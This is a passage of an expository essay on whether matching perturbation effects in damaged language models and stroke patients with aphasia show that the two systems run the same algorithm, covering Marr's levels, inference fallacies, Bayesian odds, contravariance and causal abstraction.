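# Whether matching perturbation effects in language models and brains show that they run the same algorithm

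## Algorithms, brains, language models and the ways to perturb them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. In 2025 and 2026 several research groups deliberately damaged language models and compared the resulting errors with those of people with aphasia, the loss or impairment of language after brain damage, usually a stroke. Other experimenters feed the same garbled sentences to people and models, or alter a model's internal activity while it runs and compare the effect with brain recordings. These are all perturbation experiments, in which something changes a system's input, parts or internal activity and researchers measure the effect. Some researchers take a close match between the effects in brains and language models as evidence that both compute language in the same way.

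Suppose a stroke patient calls a drawing of a sheep a "goat", and a language model that accepts pictures makes the same error after researchers add noise to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) opens with a schematic of this kind, in which people with aphasia and damaged models both produce "goat", "ship" and "sheeb". The shared "goat" shows at least that sheep and goats lie close together in both systems, so that a disturbance can turn one into the other. But that would be true of almost anything that has learned to name animals, since sheep and goats look alike and appear in the same sentences. A clerk using a filing cabinet ordered by kind of animal could make the same mistake. Fridriksson and colleagues warn that such alignment does not imply that the mechanisms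 are equivalent. Testing for equivalence requires first defining what it would mean for two such different systems to work in the same way.

### What "the same algorithm" means

The usual starting point is the neuroscientist David Marr's proposal that an information-processing system can be explained at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it follows. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels with a supermarket cash register. The register computes a sum. It might add decimal digits, starting with the rightmost column and carrying, or it might use binary. Its parts might be gears or silicon. In their language example, a model completes sentences grammatically (computation) by locating the subject,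 working out whether it is singular or plural and choosing a verb to fit (algorithm), and a particular set of units encodes the number of the subject (implementation).

Nobody thinks that a brain and a computer chip share an implementation. They do overlap somewhat at the computational level, because both systems name sheep. The dispute is about the algorithmic level in between, which is equally obscure in both systems. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that people wrote down a language model's training objective but not its algorithm. Training produces the algorithm, and researchers have to find out afterwards what it is.

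Two systems are input-output equivalent when they give the same output for every input, regardless of how they compute it. Equivalent systems can run different algorithms, as two ways of sorting the list 5, 2, 4, 1 show. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and places each among those already in order, producing [2, 5], then [2, 4, 5], then [1, 2, 4, 5]. Merge sort splits the list in half, orders each half to get [2, 5] and [1, 4], and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both sort any list correctly, but the number of comparisons they make can differ greatly. On a list of 1,000 numbers that is already in order, a standard insertion sort, which checks each new number against the ordered ones from the largest down, makes 999 comparisons. On the same list reversed, it makes 499,500. Merge sort makes about 5,000 in either case.

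The two algorithms also leave different results when interrupted. If both are stopped just before the last stage, insertion sort leaves 2, 4, 5, 1 and merge sort leaves 2, 5, 1, 4. Perturbation experiments build on the intuition that interference can reveal steps that normal performance doesn't show.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called input-output equivalence "weak" and held explanations of the mind to a harder standard, strong equivalence. A strongly equivalent program produces the same outputs as a person, using the same algorithm built from the same basic operations. Algorithmic equivalence, the notion at issue for brains and language models, is a little less strict. It requires the same function to be computed through the same intermediate steps, at a stated level of detail, and leaves open what lies below that level. Pylyshyn (1984), in the chapter *Constraining Functional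 Architecture*, argued that behaviour can be evidence for more than weak equivalence, because it comes in more than one kind. Some of it is the output that a theory has to reproduce. The rest, such as reaction times or what people say when they think aloud, is evidence about the process behind the output. A program that worked out the right answer and then printed a plausible reaction time would fit the data without explaining them, because the time has to result from how the program does the task. Using merge sort and insertion sort as examples, he also argued that the total number of steps depends on the machine and means little, but the way that number varies from input to input is a property of the algorithm. On his account, a match in that pattern is necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient.

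Errors can also help identify the procedure that produced them. Pylyshyn cites a model called BUGGY, based entirely on the mistakes children make in arithmetic, mainly subtraction. Much of what looks like random carelessness comes from following a definite procedure with a faulty rule in it. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, will get 26 for 52 − 38. We can infer a good deal about the child's steps from this error, because few other procedures would lead to it.

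A regularity in behaviour can also have nothing to do with the machinery that produces it. In his class notes *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn imagines an unknown box that emits electrical blips. A double blip usually comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. One could study the wiring for years without finding the reason, which is that the box transmits English in Morse code and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box switched to German, the pattern would disappear. A second box with completely different wiring would show the same pattern as long as it also transmitted English. People and language models both use English, so "goat" for "sheep" could also reflect a regularity of the language rather than of the machinery.

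Whether two algorithms count as the same can also depend on how finely their steps are described. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, compare two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One divides and keeps the remainder, while the other subtracts repeatedly. For 21 and 6, division takes two steps (21 divided by 6 leaves 3, and 6 divided by 3 leaves nothing, so the answer is 3), and subtraction takes four. It is debatable whether these are the same algorithm. On a very simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions no longer differ. Blass and colleagues argue that no precise definition will capture the everyday notion of "the same algorithm". An earlier paper by Gurevich and Huggins (1998) makes the same point in its title,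 *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

Whether two systems have the same algorithm depends on how finely it is described. If naming is described only as turning a picture into a word, every system that can do it has the same algorithm, but in a fine enough description probably no two people do. The claim that a model and a brain run the same algorithm therefore has no definite content until whoever makes it lists the steps and fixes the level of detail. Causal abstraction, a formal relation between a detailed system and a simpler algorithm, requires both.

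### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. Several of the stroke comparisons use one called LLaVA 1.6, an older and fairly small model whose weights anyone can download and alter. It joins a vision network to Vicuna-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Vicuna has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Words are split into fragments based on how often strings of characters appear in written text, not on how they sound. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, 5,120 in Vicuna, which serves as the running state for that position in the text. The state passes through a stack of layers, 40 in Vicuna, and each layer adds its output to it.

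A layer consists mainly of attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model has to predict the verb. The feed-forward block then transforms the running state at each position separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. Experts are convenient to damage because researchers can disable one and leave the others intact.

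After the last layer, the model converts the running state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program chooses one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the main phase of training, the only task is to predict the next token. An optimisation procedure goes through enormous amounts of text and slightly adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. When the input includes a picture, the vision network first turns it into lists of numbers the same size as those used for tokens, and these go through the 40 layers in the same way.

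When shown a drawing of a sheep, an intact model gives "sheep" the highest probability. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* that words related in meaning get systematically higher probabilities than unrelated ones, so "goat" is a runner-up even in the intact model. Anything that reduces the lead of "sheep" may cause the model to answer "goat" instead.

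### Language in the brain, and how it fails

Human language relies on the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas, usually on the left, that respond selectively to language. A stroke cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain and kills tissue there. The dead region follows the territory of an artery rather than the borders between functional areas. Roughly a third of acute strokes cause aphasia.

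Clinicians classify aphasia by symptoms, mainly how fluently someone speaks, how well they understand, and whether they can repeat what they hear. In Broca's aphasia, speech is slow and effortful and often lacks small grammatical words, while comprehension is comparatively good. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but full of wrong or invented words, and comprehension is poor. Repetition is impaired in both. People with conduction aphasia speak fluently and understand fairly well but have great trouble repeating. Anomic aphasia is mainly a difficulty in finding words, and global aphasia is a severe impairment of all language abilities. Broca's aphasia is traditionally associated with damage to the left frontal lobe and Wernicke's with damage to the back of the left temporal lobe, but the damage varies considerably among people with the same type. Some types are also much more common than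 others in research samples. In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) had a diagnosis for 110 stroke survivors, of whom 47 had Broca's aphasia and 5 had Wernicke's.

People with every type of aphasia have difficulty naming things, so much of the comparison with models relies on naming. The standard test is the Philadelphia Naming Test, a set of 175 drawings. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sort the answers into seven categories and give examples for a drawing of a butterfly, along with outputs from their damaged copies of LLaVA.

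| Response | What it is | For "butterfly" | From a damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The target word or a variant of it | butterfly | |
| Semantic error | Real word, related in meaning only | moth | "corn" for peas |
| Formal error | Real word, related in sound only | buttercup | "pair" for pear |
| Mixed error | Real word, related in both | dragonfly | "pencil" for pen |
| Unrelated error | Real word, related in neither | table | "ideas" for tractor |
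| Neologism | Not a word | flitterfly | "sassd" for tractor |
| No response | Silence, a description, or giving up | "I don't know" | |

The proportions of the seven types make up an error profile. The categories vary somewhat between studies. Some researchers split neologisms into nonwords that share sounds with the target, like "sheeb", and abstruse neologisms that do not. Fridriksson and colleagues merge formal errors and nonwords into phonemic errors. Their schematic also labels "ship" a mixed error, but by the definitions in the table it is a formal error, because "ship" is related to "sheep" only in sound.

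The error types matter because many researchers think they have different causes. In the psychologist Gary Dell's account of naming, the speaker first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. Trouble with selection leads to semantic, mixed and unrelated errors, while trouble with assembly leads to formal errors, nonwords and neologisms. Either can result in silence. In a model like LLaVA, words of similar meaning compete, but there is no step that assembles speech sounds. The patient and the model could therefore produce "goat" by a similar route, but not "sheeb", even if their answers are scored alike.

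### Perturbations and matches

Altered input is the only perturbation that researchers can apply to people and models in identical form. For example, they shuffle the words of a sentence or delete some of them, then present the result to a person in a scanner and to a model.

A lesion is lasting damage to part of a system. In a person it is dead tissue, in a place that nobody chose, and the survivor has often had months or years to adapt. In a model, researchers zero, overwrite or add noise to weights or units of their choosing, and can repeat this thousands of times from the same starting point. A lesion that removes a part's contribution altogether, usually by setting it to zero or to its mean, is called an ablation. Yang and colleagues instead add noise by multiplying each targeted weight by 1 + ε, where ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation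 σ. Each lesion has a location (which of the 40 layers) and a dose, which combines the share of that layer's 5,120 units targeted and the size of σ. Their σ ranges from 1.1 to 2.0, and even at 1.1 about 18 percent of the targeted weights change sign.

Stimulation and steering are temporary. Surgeons can stimulate the brain by passing a current through a patch of exposed cortex, and researchers can apply magnetic pulses from outside the skull. Steering is the counterpart in a model, and it adds a chosen direction to the running state without changing the weights. Models also allow interchange interventions, which no one can carry out on a living brain. An interchange intervention replaces an internal state during one input with the state from another input.

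Researchers' definitions of a match vary as much as their methods of perturbing the system. The easiest match to get is in types of error, such as the shared "goat" response to a single picture. With seven error types and thousands of settings to try, most of the types are likely to turn up at least once. The same label can also cover different failures. Fridriksson and colleagues observe that a patient who gives no answer has often tried and failed to retrieve the word, whereas an empty output from a heavily damaged model may just mean that text generation has collapsed.

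A match in proportions is a stricter test, because the damaged model has to make each type of error about as often as the patient does. But the seven proportions add up to one, so only six of them can vary freely, and they leave out which pictures went wrong. A patient and a model could each make 20 semantic errors in 175 drawings without making any of them on the same drawings. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared errors picture by picture.

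Dependence on location is harder to compare, because no one knows in advance which layer should correspond to which brain area. Researchers can instead look for a similar division of labour, where damage in one place mainly causes semantic errors and damage in another mainly causes errors of sound. Dose has no common unit either, since there is no way to convert millilitres of dead tissue into values of σ. Nearly everything gets worse with more damage, so it is more informative to compare the order in which the types of error appear and fade as the damage grows.

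Altered input often produces no naming errors to count. Researchers then measure reading time or the strength of the brain's response in people, and how well the model predicts the next word. The effects match if the alterations that disturb people most also disturb the model most. The dose is the amount of scrambling. With stimulation and steering, researchers look for the same change in behaviour or recorded activity, produced at corresponding sites if they can pair them. The change should also grow in a similar way with the current in the brain and the size of the added direction in the model.

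## How far matching effects can support a claim of shared algorithms

Comparable effects of perturbations in language models and the brain "would suggest algorithmic equivalence", according to Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*. They don't spell out the reasoning, but it presumably goes like this:

1. Perturbing the brain changes language in a particular pattern.
2. A corresponding perturbation changes a language model's output in the same pattern.
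3. If the brain and the model ran the same algorithm, corresponding perturbations would have matching effects.
4. Therefore, the brain and the model run the same algorithm.

Premise 1 is safe because clinicians have described such patterns since the nineteenth century. Premise 2 has to be tested by experiment, although it is hard to say what counts as "corresponding" when one system has dead tissue and the other has noisy weights. Premise 3 is less obvious than it looks, because damage can affect two systems differently even when they run the same algorithm. Suppose two computers run the same sorting program, but one keeps a backup copy of everything in memory. If we wipe a tenth of the working memory in each, the computer with the backup will still sort correctly, while the other will lose numbers. So a shared algorithm makes matching effects likely at best.

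Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 3 is that a shared algorithm would produce matching effects, but the conclusion requires the converse, that matching effects imply a shared algorithm. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, identify a recurring mistake in research that compares neural networks with brain recordings. In their reconstruction, researchers assume that if a network correlates with human data, it does what people do. The researchers then observe a correlation and conclude that the network does what people do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes the first premise when it is stated plainly. The defensible premise is the converse, that if a network did what people do, it would correlate with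 human data.

The way researchers treat failures supports that diagnosis. An image classifier can agree with people about ordinary photographs but call a panda a gibbon after a change to the pixels that no person can see. Anyone who believed that agreement with people guarantees a humanlike process would have to revise their view. According to Guest and Martin, researchers usually blame the training instead, or look for something humanlike in the mistake. They therefore count successes as evidence for the model but hardly count failures against it. The same can happen in lesion studies, because a researcher whose damaged model makes the wrong errors can always try damaging another layer or adding a bit more noise.

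Their simplest example is a pair of clocks with identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. Both show the right time, but studying the inside of one teaches you nothing about the inside of the other. An experimenter could fairly reply that perturbation can tell them apart, since only the clockwork one will stop if nobody winds them. But the perturbation has to be well chosen, because hitting the clocks with a hammer would stop both.

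Scientists rarely reason by deduction. They usually infer the best available explanation, which has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin accept this kind of inference if there are good explanations to choose from, but they suspect that the study of brains through neural networks hasn't reached that stage. They also don't think that adding "probably" to the premises helps if the implication runs in the wrong direction. Probability can still show how much the inference depends on the competing explanations.

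### How much a match should change the odds

In a hypothetical case, someone about to run an experiment gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that a model and the brain share an algorithm at some stated level of detail. A shared algorithm would produce matching perturbation effects with probability 0.9, and the rival explanations taken together would produce them with probability 0.7. These rivals might include a regularity of English, or the way damage affects any system in which similar words lie close together.

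Among 1,000 cases like this, 100 have a shared algorithm, and 90 of those show the match. Of the other 900, 630 also show it. A shared algorithm is therefore present in 90 of the 720 matches, so observing a match raises its probability only from 0.1 to 0.125. If the match had a probability of only 0.1 under the rival explanations, instead of 0.7, then 90 of the 900 would show it. A shared algorithm would be present in 90 of 180 matches, a probability of 0.5.

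The table also shows the same calculation for someone who starts at 0.5, and for experiments in which the match does not appear. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Probability before | Rivals predict a match with | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The model fits the human data equally well in every row, so whether a result is strong or weak depends on how often the match would occur without a shared algorithm. Damaging one language model and comparing it with patients doesn't measure that. Estimating it requires damaging systems that work differently and seeing how often they also match.

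Repeated matches add limited support. With the 0.7 figure, it takes nine independent matches to raise the probability of a shared algorithm from 0.1 to above 0.5. Matches from three sizes of the same model tested on the same drawings are far from independent, because whatever produces a spurious match in one will probably produce it in the others.

The 0.7 figure is, if anything, too low for an error as easy to produce as the shared "goat". It should be lower for a match in the order in which error types appear as damage grows, or in the particular drawings that produce errors.

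### Interventions and hard tasks

Matching perturbation effects support a claim of shared algorithms better than a plain correlation between model activity and brain activity does, partly because perturbation experiments intervene. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) gives an example. Models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. They can do this because they carry information about the length of written words, and longer words tend to have more speech sounds, which the auditory cortex responds to. When Toneva's group located the information about word length inside a model and disrupted it, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

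An intervention can show that a match is accidental. It can also show that a part is causally involved in a behaviour, which a correlation cannot. But knowing that a part is involved reveals fairly little about what it does. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises many studies of model internals for identifying a component with a causal effect but not establishing what it does. Suppose damage to a brain area makes a person say "goat" instead of "sheep", and damage to a layer of a model causes the same error. Both parts are causally involved in naming, but the brain area might store what sheep look like, while the layer suppresses words that compete with the right one.

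A second reason to favour the inference is that language is hard. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so the more alike any two systems that can do it are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) contrast telling two simple shapes apart on a grey background with sorting photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories. Many kinds of network can do the first, but far fewer can do the second. They define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second, which makes the principle true by definition. Whether a given task is hard enough to leave only one kind of solution is an empirical question.

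Their evidence comes from vision. Networks trained only to categorise photographs, without any brain data, predicted the responses of neurons in several areas of the monkey visual cortex. Cao and Yamins argue that this would be close to a miracle if the networks and the cortex had nothing important in common. They borrow a test from the philosopher Ronald Giere, who illustrated it with the discovery of the structure of DNA. A particular pattern of spots on an X-ray photograph was very likely if the proposed structure was right and very unlikely if the real structure was quite different. Those are the two likelihoods in the hypothetical calculation above, and Cao and Yamins try to show that the second is low in their case. Untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that correspond to the wrong brain area and neurons from other brain areas all predicted the recordings less well. A match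 between damaged models and patients needs controls of the same kind.

They also say the principle should fail if evolution settled by accident on one of several workable solutions. And where two systems do different tasks with different resources, we should expect different solutions. This second condition makes the principle hard to apply to language. A model like LLaVA learned to predict the next token of a text. People use language to get things from each other, usually out loud and in real time, and no one knows how much of that involves the same task.

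In a more ambitious version, *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, August 2026) proves theorems about when two networks that solve the same task must also match internally. The paper calls two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, which can mix units freely, turns one layer's activity into the other's. It calls them strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from a change of scale.

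Their first theorem assumes that two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinear step. A common step sets negative values to zero, which leaves a kink where a unit's value crosses zero. Linear maps can't smooth out a kink, so if the two layers are still weakly aligned after the step, their kinks must fall in the same places and their units must match. This only works for units that the task uses. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task can't be done with fewer than 600 of them, at least 60 percent of the layer's units must have a match.

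The second theorem reaches a stronger conclusion from a weaker assumption. If the final layers of two networks are weakly aligned, and no layer contains redundant units, then the alignment extends backwards and the earlier layers match unit by unit. There are exceptions, but a network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of being one. In transformers, the unit-by-unit match holds inside the feed-forward blocks, and a similar result holds for attention heads. The running state that the layers pass along is only weakly aligned.

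This result would be impressive if it applied to brains, because layers that correspond step by step would come very close to a shared algorithm. But the theorems assume that both networks are minimal, meaning free of redundant units, and that training doesn't steer them towards the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave both assumptions for future work, and only speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. The backward argument also requires the final layers to agree, and it isn't clear what the final layer of the brain's language network would be, or why it should agree with a language model's probabilities for 32,000 tokens. Ablation can at least test minimality, because removing any unit from a network without redundant units should impair performance.

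Contravariance supports a shared algorithm before any perturbation experiment is run. Someone who finds it convincing starts with a probability of 0.5 in the table rather than 0.1. If the match still has a probability of 0.7 under the rival hypotheses, the lesion experiment raises that person's starting probability only to 0.56. They may well be right that the brain and the model share an algorithm, but very little of their confidence would come from the data on stroke patients.

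### Mimicry and flexible fits

In the 1970s, psychologists argued about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as something like lists of statements. In 1978 John Anderson argued that behaviour could not settle the matter, because a theory of one kind can mimic a theory of the other. For example, we can change any theory in which the mind operates on pictures by replacing each picture with a coded description from which one could rebuild it. Whenever the first theory has the mind rotate a picture, the second has it decode the description, do the equivalent of the rotation and encode the result, so the two theories always give the same answers.

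Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem didn't support this conclusion. The fallacies Hayes-Roth lists include assuming that the states of rival theories translate into each other one to one, and that a theory of statements deserves as much credit as a theory of pictures merely because it can account for the same data.

Perturbation makes mimicry harder because the mimic contains a decoder and an encoder that the original lacks, and damage to either should cause errors that the original never makes. This advantage disappears if the experimenter can choose where to damage the mimic, since damaging only the part between them restores the match. Experimenters have this choice in a lesion study that tries every layer and keeps the one that matches best.

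Researchers went further in the dispute over serial and parallel processing, working out exactly when two very different mechanisms become indistinguishable. In one task, a person sees a short list of digits, then a single digit, and says whether it was on the list. Longer lists take longer to answer, as if people check the items one at a time. If each check takes 40 milliseconds on average, four items take an average of 160. But people might instead check all four at once with a fixed amount of capacity. Each check would then start at a quarter of full speed, and the first to finish would take 40 milliseconds on average. Its capacity would go to the remaining three, the next would finish an average of 40 milliseconds later, and so on up to 160. If the individual check times follow an exponential distribution, the two mechanisms produce identical distributions of total times.

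Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". One reason is that researchers tend to confuse whether processing is serial or parallel with other questions, such as how much capacity there is and whether the search stops once it finds the digit. But Townsend never concluded that the question was hopeless. The full title of his 1990 paper, *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, states that the two can and should be distinguished, and in it he criticizes many studies for claiming to have settled the matter with weak designs.

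A better design can use two perturbations, one that slows the check of one digit and another that slows the check of a different digit. In a strictly serial search through the whole list, the two delays add up. If the checks run in parallel and independently, and all must finish before the response, the delays can overlap, so the total delay can be less than their sum. The experimenter chooses these perturbations because the two mechanisms predict different combined effects. A single lesion that slowed everything would not distinguish the mechanisms.

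Roberts and Pashler (2000) make a similar general point in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, which attacks the habit of supporting psychological theories by showing how closely they fit the data. They argue that readers need to know three things that a good fit doesn't show: how many possible outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those outcomes, and how likely those outcomes were in the first place.

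All three apply to damaged language models. If researchers can produce nearly any error profile by changing the layer and the dose, matching a particular patient's profile means little. The patient's profile is also measured imprecisely. Someone who makes 20 semantic errors in naming 175 drawings could easily make 12 or 28 on another occasion by chance, so models with quite different error rates may all match. And if all patients with severe aphasia have roughly similar profiles, a model that matches one will roughly match the rest. A match would be more persuasive if there were profiles that the damaged model could not produce at any setting, and patients never had them.

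Critics replied that respected theories, including Kepler's, had been accepted because they fit the data well. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* counts Kepler's work as good practice, because it was clear what his theory ruled out and the observations could have contradicted it.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often flexible fitting picks out the wrong network. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out, then used each fitted network to generate artificial judgements. When they fitted all 20 networks from scratch to these artificial judgements, the network that had generated them was the best predictor less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of trials.

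The method did better than guessing, which would have been right 5 percent of the time. But the true source was always among the 20 candidates, which nobody can assume for the brain. The misidentifications also came largely from the adjustment, which made the networks resemble one another. Choosing a layer and an amount of noise involves far fewer adjustable numbers, so the problem may well be milder for lesions. A similar simulation could measure it, with one damaged model standing in for the patient.

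### Who believes what, and what would change their minds

The most optimistic view is that systems which handle language have to compute it in similar ways. Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive psychologist at Google DeepMind, says in The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* that the evidence suggests prediction and comprehension are "bottlenecked through similar computations across a wide range of systems". A system that was just as good at language but computed it in a plainly different way would refute this view. Sentences that models and people process differently would weaken it, and Evelina Fedorenko and Eghbal Hosseini have looked for some. They constructed sentences that different language models represented differently internally, and none of the models matched human brain responses to them. The models did match human responses to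 sentences that they all represented similarly. These results fit the idea of a common core of computation, but they fit equally well with the idea that some sentences have properties any competent system will pick up.

The Transmitter also reports what may be the best example of a lesion experiment whose result could have failed to match the brain. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a vision network to recognise both faces and objects, and then disabled parts of it. Some lesions impaired face recognition and others impaired object recognition, much as one would expect from the specialised areas in the human brain. For comparison they tried food, for which no one had found a specialised area in the visual cortex. They expected no separation in the network but found one, and other groups have since found areas in the human brain that respond to food. This match supports a claim about the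 division of labour, but not one about shared algorithms, because two systems can both set aside units for food and still recognise it by different steps.

Yamins and Nayebi hold that for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable. Their view would be weakened if brains or trained networks were full of redundant units, or if two systems solved the same hard task equally well but no linear map could align their internals. Cao and Yamins judge the match by whether it is clearly better than the controls. If networks trained on an unrelated task matched the brain just as well, Cao and Yamins would have no reason to attribute the match to the shared task.

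Toneva takes a middle position and thinks researchers should treat language models like laboratory mice, as complicated systems that nobody designed to test a theory of the brain. They can be worth studying even if they are not accurate models of people. On this view, a match is a reason to look for its cause, which may be as simple as word length. Fridriksson and colleagues take a similar position when they warn about their own stroke data.

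Tosato and colleagues think there is an algorithmic gap between language models and brains. Their main evidence is that quite different kinds of network, including older ones that read word by word and have no attention heads, all develop internal activity that correlates with the brain's. These networks can't all be running the brain's algorithm, so the correlation can't be evidence that any one of them is. Tosato and colleagues also cite feedback loops in the brain that transformers lack, and people's ability to learn continually and from each other. But they wrote the sentence about comparable perturbation effects, so they have in effect named the finding that would change their minds. By their own reasoning they should ask for more than that, because if several quite different networks all made a patient's errors when damaged, the match would be no better as evidence than the correlations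 they reject.

On the most sceptical view, more matches won't help. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) criticise Centaur, a language model trained further on about 10 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. Orr and colleagues argue that it would have done about as well with data from creatures whose memories grow clearer with time, or who remember long lists better than short ones. Traditional theories of cognition rule out such creatures. Orr and colleagues want a theory to give a mechanism, stated in terms of cognition, that makes some behaviour impossible. Guest and Martin likewise ask researchers to name the mechanism first and then derive the match from it. For a damaged language model, researchers would have to write down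 the steps by which the model and the patient supposedly get from the drawing to the word, and predict which lesions should break which step.

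## A formal test of whether two systems run the same algorithm

Causal abstraction makes the claim that a system runs a certain algorithm testable. A researcher writes down the algorithm's steps, specifies which parts of the system carry them out, and checks whether changing those parts has the effects that the algorithm predicts. The test applies to one system at a time, at Marr's algorithmic level. Two systems run the same algorithm, at the chosen level of detail, if both pass the test for it.

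### Two ways to add three numbers

Two programs each add three numbers, a, b and c. Program A computes a + b and then adds c. Program B computes b + c and then adds a. The programs give the same output for every input, but each computes an intermediate sum that the other doesn't.

We can draw each program as a causal graph, with arrows to each variable from the variables it directly depends on. In A, arrows run from a and b to the variable a + b, and from a + b and c to the output. To intervene on a variable, we cut its incoming arrows, set it to a value we choose and run the rest of the program. In an interchange intervention, we use the value the variable had in a run on a different input.

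The table shows what happens to a run on (1, 2, 3). The swapped values in the last row come from a run on (4, 5, 7), where A computes a + b = 9 and B computes b + c = 12.

| Change during the run on (1, 2, 3) | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| a set to zero | 5 | 5 |
| b set to zero | 4 | 4 |
| c set to zero | 3 | 3 |
| Intermediate sum set to zero | 3 | 1 |
| Intermediate sum swapped in from (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 |

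Lesioning an input has the same effect on both systems, because setting a to zero amounts to running the program on (0, 2, 3), and equivalent programs give the same output for every input. An experimenter who records only the final output therefore cannot distinguish two such systems by altering their inputs. Intervening on the intermediate sums does distinguish them.

Even internal lesions can mislead a researcher who doesn't know which values they change. On the input (1, 2, 3), setting a + b to zero in A gives 3, and so does setting c to zero in B. A researcher looking for matching effects would find a match here, but on (1, 2, 4) the same two lesions give 4 and 3.

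### Intervening, then mapping

We can read the variables of A and B in their code. In a neural network we see only the numerical values of the units, so we also need a map from those values to the algorithm's variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows how this works with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The task presents two pairs of objects and asks whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise.

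The candidate algorithm checks whether each of two pairs of objects matches, then checks whether those two results agree. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that carries it out. The network takes four numbers, x₁ to x₄, one for each object. Two units in its first hidden layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero only when x₁ and x₂ are the same. Two more units do the same for x₃ and x₄, and four further units lead to the output.

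The map assigns the first two units to the variable "first pair matches", which is true when the two units are equal, and assigns the next two to the corresponding variable for the second pair. The other four units correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The standard definition, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out compactly, allows some parts to be left out as long as the groups of parts don't overlap. It also requires that each variable be able to take all its values.

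Now run the network on (5, 5, 2, 7). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. We can change this in two ways:

1. Intervene, then map. Replace the values of the first two units, 0 and 0, with the values they have when the first pair is (3, 8), which are 0 and 5. Let the network finish, and translate its final state into the algorithm's variables.
2. Map, then intervene. Translate the original state into the algorithm's variables, set "first pair matches" to false, and let the algorithm finish.

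Both routes end with two pairs that differ and the answer "yes". Let L be the network, H the algorithm, τ the map from the network's states to the algorithm's, and ω the rule that pairs each intervention i on the network with one on the algorithm. The requirement is τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)). Trained networks rarely satisfy this perfectly, so researchers report the share of interchange interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

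The equation has to hold for every intervention in some agreed set, so the result depends on the set. Programs A and B each pass the test for the other if the set contains only changes to the input, but not if it includes changes to the intermediate sums. The usual choice is interchange interventions, which put parts of the system only into states that some real input produces.

The lesions in the stroke comparisons fall outside that set. Noise in the weights can push a network into states that no input produces, and it changes how a part works on every later input, whereas an interchange intervention sets a value once. Geiger and colleagues' definition of interventions is broad enough to cover such lesions because it allows replacing a whole mechanism, such as turning one kind of logic gate into another. But to use the equation in a lesion study, researchers would have to specify both sides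 of it. If naming consists of selecting a word and then assembling its sounds, they would have to specify which change to those two steps corresponds to noise of a given size in layer 20. A match between a damaged model's errors and a patient's doesn't identify that change.

### A map that does the work

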